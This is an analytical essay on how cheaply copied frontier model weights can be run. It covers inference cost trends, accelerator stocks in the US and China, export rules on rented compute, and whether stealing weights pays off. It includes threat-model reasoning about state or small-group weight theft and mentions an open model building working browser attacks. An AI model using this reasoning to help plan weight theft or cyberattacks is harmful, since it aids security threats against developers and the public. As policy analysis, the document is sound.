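Tadepalli objects that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the laboratory has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Under the formula above, if the price of compute is constant, the laboratory does best to buy K times as much. Labour then speeds up progress by a factor of K^0.55 and compute by a factor of K^0.45, for a total of K. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. If AI and the extra compute together account for METR's 80%, AI contributes 44% and the compute 36%.

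Two of METR's conclusions don't answer the objection. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the chips that train a company's final models are separate from those that test its researchers' ideas. METR also found no bottleneck in experiment compute, but a company that can buy enough chips wouldn't have one.

The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that the price of compute stays constant. A laboratory may have to take extra chips away from paying customers, at a rising cost, and would then add fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. That seems steep, but outsiders don't know what Anthropic's chips cost it or how many it uses for experiments.

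The dispute is partly about whether to credit the agents with the gains from the extra chips, which Anthropic might not have bought without them. But the difference matters in practice for an actor that can't buy more chips. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling its labour would speed up progress by only 46%, while a laboratory that also doubled its experiment compute would progress twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours regulating R&D compute.

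### How far labour can replace compute

The NanoGPT contest offers some evidence on how easily labour replaces compute. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time. At an average of 24 hours per record, their labour was worth about $90,000. Compute therefore made up only 6% to 8% of their total cost, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' total cost. One contributor told METR that ideas were the bottleneck.

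Under Tadepalli's formula, an efficient researcher spends the same share of the budget on compute however cheap labour becomes. In this comparison the share rises sharply when agents replace people, which suggests that labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. But this is weak evidence for a bottleneck, because METR gave the agents plenty of chips, which encouraged them to run experiments, and people with better ideas may need fewer tests. The comparison does provide good evidence that skilled labour can save a lot of compute on a small problem.

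Laboratories' budgets suggest a balance between labour and compute similar to that in the formula's exponents. According to Barlark, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, the exponent for labour would be somewhat below 0.5.

Anthropic's code output offers a clue to whether faster coding can make up for other research work that hasn't sped up. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This is a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

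If coding had taken up half of researchers' time and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that researchers used extra code in place of other work, or that much of the code added little. Either way, we can't tell from the rise whether code can replace a training run.

### Research within reach of a small fleet

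For an actor with few chips, the main constraint is how much chip time a convincing test takes. Suppose it can reserve 1,000 accelerators for experiments, which gives it 24,000 GPU-hours a day. The table ignores differences between chip types and the setup time for each test.

| Test | Chip time | How many 1,000 chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a NanoGPT speedup with eight runs | 1.5 GPU-hours | about 16,000 a day |
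| Developing a post-training method with InnovationEval's allowance | 3,000 GPU-hours | 8 a day |
| A $1 million test of a pre-training method, at $4 per GPU-hour | 250,000 GPU-hours | one every 10 days |

The actor could pursue formal proofs, faster code and better ways to prompt and organise agents mainly through inference, because these tasks suit search or need only short tests. METR expects that some improvements to post-training and inference will also take little compute to verify.

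This actor can also run small training experiments, whose results can be useful at much larger scales. For example, developers now widely use Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that was first created for the NanoGPT contest. InnovationEval suggests that agents alone would struggle to find something comparable in post-training, even with enough chips. A few good human researchers could help this actor more than several thousand extra agents.

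Pre-training research at frontier scale is mostly infeasible. METR notes that the effect of a new method on a frontier model may not become clear until after millions of dollars of training compute. Smaller runs can't replace these tests, because gains found at small scale don't always carry over to larger models. With 1,000 chips, ten tests at $1 million each would take about three and a half months, regardless of the number of agents working on the research.

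## How the cost of running fixed weights changes over time

An operator who can't afford a large fleet today may be able to afford one later, because AI keeps getting cheaper. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year.

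Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks: two sets of mathematics problems, the GPQA Diamond set of graduate-level science questions, a set of chess puzzles and a set of game puzzles. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted both the tokens each model used and its price per token, so a model with cheap tokens but very long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is.

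According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reach it, but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Costs also fell faster on the tests without randomised elements, which suggests that developers had optimised some models for those tests. Only a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model gets the full saving, and the holder of one fixed model can't switch.

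### Where the savings come from

Market prices for the same work fall for four main reasons: better chips, better serving software, lower profit margins, and newer models that need fewer parameters or tokens. A holder of fixed weights benefits from better chips and software but not from newer models, and it benefits from lower margins only when it rents hardware. Its costs should therefore fall more slowly than market prices.

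In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They calculated what it cost to run benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell. Among the models that offered the best value, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on problems modelled on the AIME mathematics exam. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the estimated factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points they couldn't rule out no fall at all. This is a serious gap in the evidence for research agents, whose work resembles the software tasks more than the exams.

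To estimate the effect of competition, they compared all models with open ones. Any company can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the fall in open-model prices by the improvement in computing speed per dollar. Their GPQA Diamond figures break down like this:

| Cause | Cost reduction per year | Does the holder of fixed weights gain? |
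|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.4 times | Yes, if it can get new chips |
| Competition | 1.2 times | Only through cheaper chip rental |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | Only from better serving software |

The split varies by benchmark. On the AIME problems, the same calculation attributes a factor of 2.5 to competition. The algorithms figure is what remains after the other two factors are removed. It combines the effects of serving software and newer models, so it doesn't show how much of the fall would apply to a fixed model.

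Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked 21,024 posted prices and found that the same model's price fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year, entirely because more capable models entered the market at similar prices.

The cost of serving an unchanged model may fall by more than 7% a year, because providers rarely change the price of an existing model and can keep the savings when serving it gets cheaper. A better estimate of the cost has to be based on the hardware.

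The 40% fall Zhu found is also much smaller than the thirteenfold fall Epoch AI found, mainly because Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model at each score.

### How fast a fixed model gets cheaper to run

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) reports tests of the same open model, DeepSeek R1, on successive chips. At 75 tokens a second per user, a GB200 had up to 55 times the throughput of an H100. Much of that advantage came from linking 72 chips in a rack. At 60 tokens a second, each GB200 produced almost three times as much text as a B200, a chip of the same generation in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage.

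The factor of 55 is therefore too high for an ordinary fleet, and it leaves out the higher price of newer chips. Three rough calculations give a more typical rate:

| Comparison | Total gain | Cost reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| All installed AI chips, one year apart | 1.8 times more agent inference per unit of computing speed, and 1.4 times more speed per dollar | 2.5 times |
| H200 to GB300, at the rents assumed earlier | 6 times cheaper per agent | 2.4 times, if such a step takes two years |
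| GB300 to VR200, at equal rent | 2.2 times more capacity | 2.2 times, if the step takes one year |

The top row uses Epoch AI's yearly growth figures for agentic inference capacity (4.6 times) and compute capacity (2.6 times). The other two rows use ratios from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The middle row would be 5.6 times a year if it used AgentPerf's much larger gap between the H200 and the GB300. The bottom row is probably too high, since a VR200 is likely to rent for more than a GB300.

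Newer chips probably make a fixed model 2 to 3 times cheaper to run each year. This estimate is higher than the 1.4 times that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware, because their figure covers computing speed but not memory or the links between chips. Some of the gain they attribute to algorithms may therefore come from hardware.

Software adds less, and most of its benefit comes early. Patel and colleagues found that B200 throughput on R1 doubled at some speeds in about four months, and that the GB200's maximum rose by 20% in a little over one month. On the H200, one widely used set-up didn't improve in four months, because engineers had already brought it close to the hardware's limit. Storing the weights less precisely can also help. The GB300's lead over the H100 was up to 65 times with 8-bit numbers and up to 100 times with 4-bit numbers.

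An actor with unfamiliar closed weights might use software improvements to cut its running costs by a factor of two or more in the first few months, because its initial set-up would be poor. After that, an operator who keeps the same chips should expect its costs to stay almost flat. The table shows how far costs diverge at these rates for a task that costs $1,000 today.

| Situation | After one year | After two years |
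|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same chips, well-tuned software | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fixed weights, newest chips (2.5 times a year) | $400 | $160 |
| Cheapest model on the market (5 times a year) | $200 | $40 |
| Cheapest model on the market (13 times a year) | $77 | $6 |

The bottom row probably overstates the second year's price drop, because prices fall much more slowly as time passes. The row for the newest chips could also be optimistic. Tom's Hardware reports that energy and computing hardware became much more expensive in 2026, and an operator who rents chips would have to pay those higher prices.

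### Cheaper tokens but more of them

The cost of getting the best available score rises over time, even as the price of a given score falls. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Their estimate uses only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

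Higher spending also accounts for part of the apparent progress. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast at constant cost. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement on the AIME problems and SWE-bench Verified.

A fixed model's token use per task stays the same over time if its operator gives it the same tasks and budgets. The operator's costs rise only if it gives the model harder tasks or larger budgets to keep up with newer models.

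Zhu also estimated the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it generated on a fixed set of tests. The data didn't establish that this price fell after adjusting for quality. The test was weak because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to all earlier months, and because the data included only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that the data can't confirm or refute Epoch AI's result.

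### Does the burden last?

Ord considers the cost of longer reasoning a lasting burden, because a developer can't spread it over more users the way it can spread the cost of training.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is mostly temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Suppose it costs $50,000 to have the first capable AI rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Ord's data on agent costs covered only models that were state of the art at release, so it couldn't show how much the cost of the same capability later fell.

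Epoch AI attributes the fall in price to smaller models that learn to imitate larger ones, models that reason more concisely, more efficient serving, and cheaper chips. Someone running fixed weights benefits only from the last two. If their costs fell 2.5-fold a year, the $50,000 job would still cost $20,000 after one year and $8,000 after two, 16 times the market price in Epoch AI's example. So even if Epoch AI is right about the market, Ord's description better fits someone running fixed weights.

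Better use of inference on the same model probably won't cut costs much. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that common inference-time techniques rarely led to meaningful savings on existing models.

Market prices may not keep falling at their current pace either. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size will lack strong general abilities as agents, however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models (small models trained on a larger one's outputs) also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. If so, a large fixed model would stay competitive on difficult agent work for longer than the price data suggest.

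### How long a copied model stays worth running

A model with fixed weights stays the same while its alternatives improve. Open models matter most here because anyone can download a newer one and run it on the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

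If the lag stays at four months, a copy of the best closed model loses its general lead about four months after it reached the frontier. An actor that obtains the weights three months after release would have about one month of that lead left. The actor's advantage would last longer in cybersecurity, or if it obtained the weights before release. These lags come from indices that average many tests, so a closed model can keep a lead in particular kinds of work.

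An open model may be the better choice for routine work even while the copied model is more capable. Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that open models offered much of the best value at low and medium prices on GPQA Diamond, while closed models mostly had the highest scores. An operator with both could use the copied model only for the hardest tasks.

The comparison with buying access is different because API customers also pay the provider's margin. Suppose API prices start at ten times the cost of the hardware. If the price of equal performance falls by a factor of 5 each year and the weight holder's costs fall by a factor of 2.5, the holder's cost advantage lasts about 3.3 years. If the market price falls by a factor of 10 each year, the advantage lasts about 20 months.

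Margins could also shrink sooner. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, though Pplware notes that they didn't test this.

### Making up for age with more inference

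An operator can use more inference compute with an older model to make up for its age. Few studies have measured how much more compute this takes, and most of those compare costs instead of compute.

| Older result | Newer result | Test | What the older result took |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, low effort, December 2025 | About 27% on FrontierMath | 8.6 times the tokens, about 3 times the cost |
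| Best score for $1.00 | Best score for $0.10, three months later | AIME problems | About 10 times the cost |
| o3 | GPT-5.6 Luna, under 18 months later | 81% on GPQA Diamond | About 725 times the cost |

Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison is the most useful for estimating hardware use because it gives token counts separately from prices. o4-mini generated 43 million tokens and GPT-5.2 generated 5 million, but each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. In the o3 comparison, the price also reflects OpenAI's margin and the size of each model, so the 725-fold price difference doesn't mean that o3 needed 725 times as much computation.

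All three comparisons use scores that the older model could reach. It is harder to tell whether an older model can reach a newer one's best score, but the results on cyber tasks allow a rough estimate. When AISI gave the best models 20 times as many tokens, their time horizon became about seven times as long. Redwood Research found that horizons double about every three months across successive models. If both rates applied to the same work, 20 times as many tokens would make up for about eight months of progress. Closing a four-month gap would take about 4 times as many tokens, and closing a gap of six and a half months would take about 10 times as many.

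These multiples are probably too low for older models, because AISI's figure comes from the best models, which generally make better use of large compute budgets. On some tasks, the older model stops improving before it reaches the required capability, so no budget is enough.

Where an open model still improves with more tokens, its lower serving cost may more than offset the cost of those tokens. By the earlier estimates, a GB300 can serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 1 to 5 running a closed frontier model, so the open model could use ten times as many tokens per task and still need fewer chips. With contexts of 262,000 tokens, however, a GB300 can serve only about 6 DeepSeek agents, and the copied model could be cheaper.

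An actor with a copied model therefore gains most from it on tasks that open models can't do at any affordable budget. The actor could find these tasks by giving an open model ten times its usual budget on a sample of hard tasks and checking which ones it still fails.

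## Who could assemble the accelerators, and what that means for weight theft

How much an actor can do with a copied frontier model depends on how many chips it can get. Public estimates of chip stocks are in H100-equivalents, while the fleet estimates above are in GB300s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, rates NVIDIA's B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A GB300 is similar to a B200 at 8-bit arithmetic.

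An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, but a GB300 can serve about eight times as many agents as an H200, according to Epoch AI's index. A stock of older chips therefore runs fewer agents than you would expect from its total in H100-equivalents. The table converts the earlier range of 1 to 5 frontier agents per GB300.

| Frontier-model agents | Inference multiplier | H100-equivalents if the chips are GB300s | H100-equivalents if they are H200s |
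|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 500–2,500 | 1,600–8,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 15,000–75,000 | 48,000–240,000 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 75,000–375,000 | 240,000–1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000–2.5 million | 1.6–8 million |

AgentPerf's larger gap between the two chips would make the H200 figures about five times higher.

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that 72% of AI compute had ended up there since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

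### From one server to a large cloud contract

A small group could afford a server or a rack. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so the GPUs for an eight-chip server would cost about $320,000 and those for a 72-chip rack about $2.9 million. A GB300 rack can serve about 4,100 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 72 to 360 running a frontier model. A small group could therefore run the fleet of 1,000 agents on an open model. Running it on a copied frontier model would take 3 to 14 racks, whose GPUs would cost $8 million to $40 million.

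A company with 10,000 GB300s, which would cost about $400 million, could run 10,000 to 50,000 frontier agents. This might match Anthropic's fleet of 30,000. Some companies claim to have used more chips than that. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those chips served agents as well as H200s do, they could run about 6,000 to 31,000 frontier agents.

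Most mid-sized states have little AI hardware. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. But ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so even a state with 0.1% of that stock would have 20,000. That would be enough to run 8,000 to 40,000 frontier agents on GB300s, or 2,500 to 12,500 on H200s.

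The largest cloud customers have far more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If all of that compute had come from GB300s, it could have run between 480,000 and 2.4 million frontier agents, so a customer of this size might be able to run the fleet of a million.

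ChinaTalk also reports that Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026. That many GB300s would run 100,000 to 500,000 frontier agents, probably enough for 30,000 tasks at a multiplier of 5. At $4 per GPU-hour, the chips would cost about $3.5 billion a year.

### China's total

ChinaTalk's April estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It has four parts:

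| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews reported both figures in October 2026 in a Russian article, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

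Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, or about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Epoch AI estimates that about half of the roughly 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. If those 140,000 chips performed as well as GB300s in full racks, which is optimistic, they could run 140,000 to 700,000 frontier agents. So the median estimate of the smuggled stock is probably enough to run Anthropic's fleet several times over, but not a million frontier agents.

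If all the compute in the April and October estimates came from H200s, China could run between 350,000 and 2.9 million frontier agents. It could clearly run a fleet of 30,000, but a fleet of a million would use a large part of that compute and might need more than the total.

H100-equivalents understate some of China's inference capacity. Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips before the United States restricted their sale in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving models.

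### Chinese-made chips for inference

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, designed two versions of its Ascend 950 for the two stages of inference. The 950PR is for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, and uses slower memory that is easier for Huawei to obtain. The 950DT has 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half as much as a B300, and suits decoding. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000, which would give it the same bandwidth per dollar as a B300.

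Supply is the main problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. Only about 320,000 of them would be 950DTs, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. These would equal at most 160,000 B300s on bandwidth alone. That could be enough for 30,000 frontier tasks at a multiplier of 5, but the number would be lower because Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's.

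Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centres, which had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The centre uses older Ascend chips and draws 170 megawatts, about three times as much power per H100-equivalent as GB300s would. If its chips served models as well as H200s do, it could run 10,000 to 51,000 frontier agents.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models. They may do so at a higher cost. The 2025 post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* criticised the AI 2027 compute forecast for ignoring China. In a reply, a defender of the forecast said Huawei's large multi-rack system was about half as cost-efficient as the hardware available to American companies.

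### Competing uses

China already uses its chips for other work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other inference need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because deployed chips are busy only about 55% of the time, meeting that need requires about 431,000 installed H100-equivalents. Training requires another 128,000.

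A fleet like Anthropic's would take 48,000 to 240,000 H200s, or between 11% and 56% of that inference base. At the high end, taking the chips from existing services would noticeably disrupt them. But China may have spare chips, because the demand-side analysis assumes that only 20% of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment and that the rest are idle, in transit or not yet installed.

The 20% is a guess, and the analysis divides by it to get its total of 2.8 million. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30%, 1.9 million. The close match with the April chip count is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

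### Export rules

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented compute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. ChinaTalk equates the limit with about 760 H100s.

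BIS previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The agency now says its rules have covered the practice since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The rule's stated aim is to stop restricted companies from training advanced models. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites, including faster weapons development and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These dangers depend on running a model as well as training it. The limit also applies to computing power used for any purpose except commercial recommender systems. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption covers ranking, filtering and suggesting content but not generating it, and that the limit is low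 enough to include large inference deployments.

Enforcement is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute. For each further 10% of those chips that the rule blocks, it estimates that China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk also says the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States. But the rule seemed to be having some effect by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports of spare data-centre capacity in Asia and of delayed releases at the Chinese developer Zhipu.

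Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell H200s to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. By the conversion used here, those chips could run 375,000 to 1.9 million frontier agents.

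### Ord's case that weights lose value

Ord imagines that training compute stays at the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times more inference per task. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated falls by a factor of about four each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone who uses the model as widely as people use today's leading models. For the same reason, open weights would become less useful and less dangerous.

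Whether inference uses more compute than training depends on how many agents are running. Ord uses 10 trillion training tokens as a typical number for a GPT-4-level model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so the compute used for training would be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens a second each, a million agents would generate that many in 17 days, but 30,000 agents would need 19 months.

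Chips work less efficiently at inference, so the real break-even point would come sooner, but newer models train on more tokens, which delays it. Ord's argument therefore fits a commercial service or a million-agent fleet well, but a fleet like Anthropic's could run for months before its inference cost as much as the training the thief avoided.

Ord also expects costly inference to lessen the immediate impact of the first human-level systems. Fewer copies could run at once, and each might cost more than a person doing the same job. Researchers and governments could then study the systems before AI transformed the economy.

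At $4 per GB300-hour, a frontier agent costs $0.80 to $4 an hour to run, or $4 to $20 at a multiplier of 5. METR valued expert labour at $150 an hour. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of an expert's, the multiplier would have to reach about 40 to 190 before the agent cost as much as the expert. API customers would reach that point sooner, since OpenAI's researchers already used at least $70 of inference per agent-hour at API prices. So the softening may be real for people who buy access to a model but much weaker for someone who holds the weights and owns the chips.

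### Testing the replies

Inference costs keep falling, which is one reply to Ord, but they probably fall too slowly to help a thief much. For someone with access to the newest chips, the cost of running fixed weights falls about 2.5-fold a year. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and in that time the cost of running a stolen copy falls by only about a quarter. A thief who can't get new chips saves even less.

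Another reply is that the chips needn't be in one place. Running 30,000 frontier agents takes 83 to 417 GB300 racks, and an operator could spread these over many ordinary data centres instead of using a giant site with a power plant next to it. But the operator would still need the same number of chips, so this doesn't answer Ord's point about cost.

A stronger objection is that a state could use its chips for research instead of selling access. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, agrees that a thief couldn't compete with the original developer on price, because it would lack the chips and economies of scale. He sees more value in using an unreleased model internally. In his hypothetical example, if a model made its developer's AI research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could get the same boost.

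The numbers support the first part of this claim. A fleet like Anthropic's, built from H200s, would take 1% to 5% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the October estimate. If the state used about a third of its chips for agents and the rest for experiments, as in the compromise split described earlier, the whole programme would take 3% to 15% of that total.

Gathering those chips could be difficult. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that China's compute varies in quality and is held by rival companies. That seriously hinders a single large training run, but it matters less for agents, which can work in separate data centres. For agents, the obstacle would be mainly political.

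The promised boost is more doubtful. Banerjee thinks weights alone reveal few of a developer's research methods, and a thief with the same accelerators should expect less than the rough doubling METR estimated at Anthropic. The boost could still be worth a few per cent of a country's chips.

Ord's argument is weakest against the last reply, that one success can be worth many runs. In an offline test, Epoch AI had the open model GLM 5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. Each attack cost about $1,000, enough to rent a single GB300 for about ten days at $4 an hour. A small group could afford many such attacks, and one success could be worth far more to it than the compute cost.

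Ord's own cost model implies the same thing. Someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before inference cost as much as training. But Epoch AI's test used an open model, so it didn't require stolen weights. Stolen weights help only when an open model fails, as GLM 5.3 did in Epoch AI's attempts on Chrome. Epoch AI thinks a stronger model might succeed there.

### Training-compute thresholds

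Some laws treat models differently depending on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Ord warns that extra inference could make a model below such a threshold as capable as one above it. Ord's rough rule is that ten times more inference is worth about five times (10⁰·⁷) more training compute.

By this rule, a fleet with a multiplier of 5 performs like one whose model had about three times the training compute. A multiplier of 100 is equivalent to 25 times the training compute, and a multiplier of 10,000 to about 630 times. Ordinary fleets therefore make the threshold only slightly less precise. An actor that uses all its chips on a few important problems could cross it by a wide margin, unless the model stops improving first.

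A combined limit on training and inference would be hard to apply, because the same model would be above it for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests adding a lower training threshold for models trained to make good use of inference, though he admits this would be more complicated. Regulators could also require developers to test models at large token budgets, which would directly measure how much capability they gain from extra inference.

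### Cloud customer checks

The November rule suggests what customer checks can catch. Its limit corresponds to about 220 B300s at their 4-bit speed, or roughly three racks, which could run about 220 to 1,100 frontier agents. The limit is therefore near the smallest of the three reference fleets. A fleet like Anthropic's would be at least 27 times the limit.

These checks suit large fleets but do little about a single valuable task on one server. They also identify the customer, not the model, so a provider may not know that a customer is running copied weights. The rule covers companies from a list of restricted countries and, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, firms that train or provide models for them. It doesn't cover other companies elsewhere. Agents can run at different sites, so regulators would need to add up each customer's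 use across providers. ChinaTalk called in April for mandatory customer reporting, which would make that possible.

### Weight security

Limits on chips reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they may make theft more attractive. A country that can't train a frontier model has more reason to steal one, and ChinaTalk asks whether the November rule will lead to more attempts. Running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than a large training programme, so chip controls can't replace securing the weights against a state.

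Developers have the most reason to protect models they haven't released. A thief who takes one gets abilities that nobody can buy or download, and has longer to use them before open models catch up. Ord's conclusion holds up better for a released model that open alternatives nearly match, because the thief gains only a short lead and still has to pay to run the model. Even then, a state with spare chips or a small group with one valuable target could find the copy worth having.
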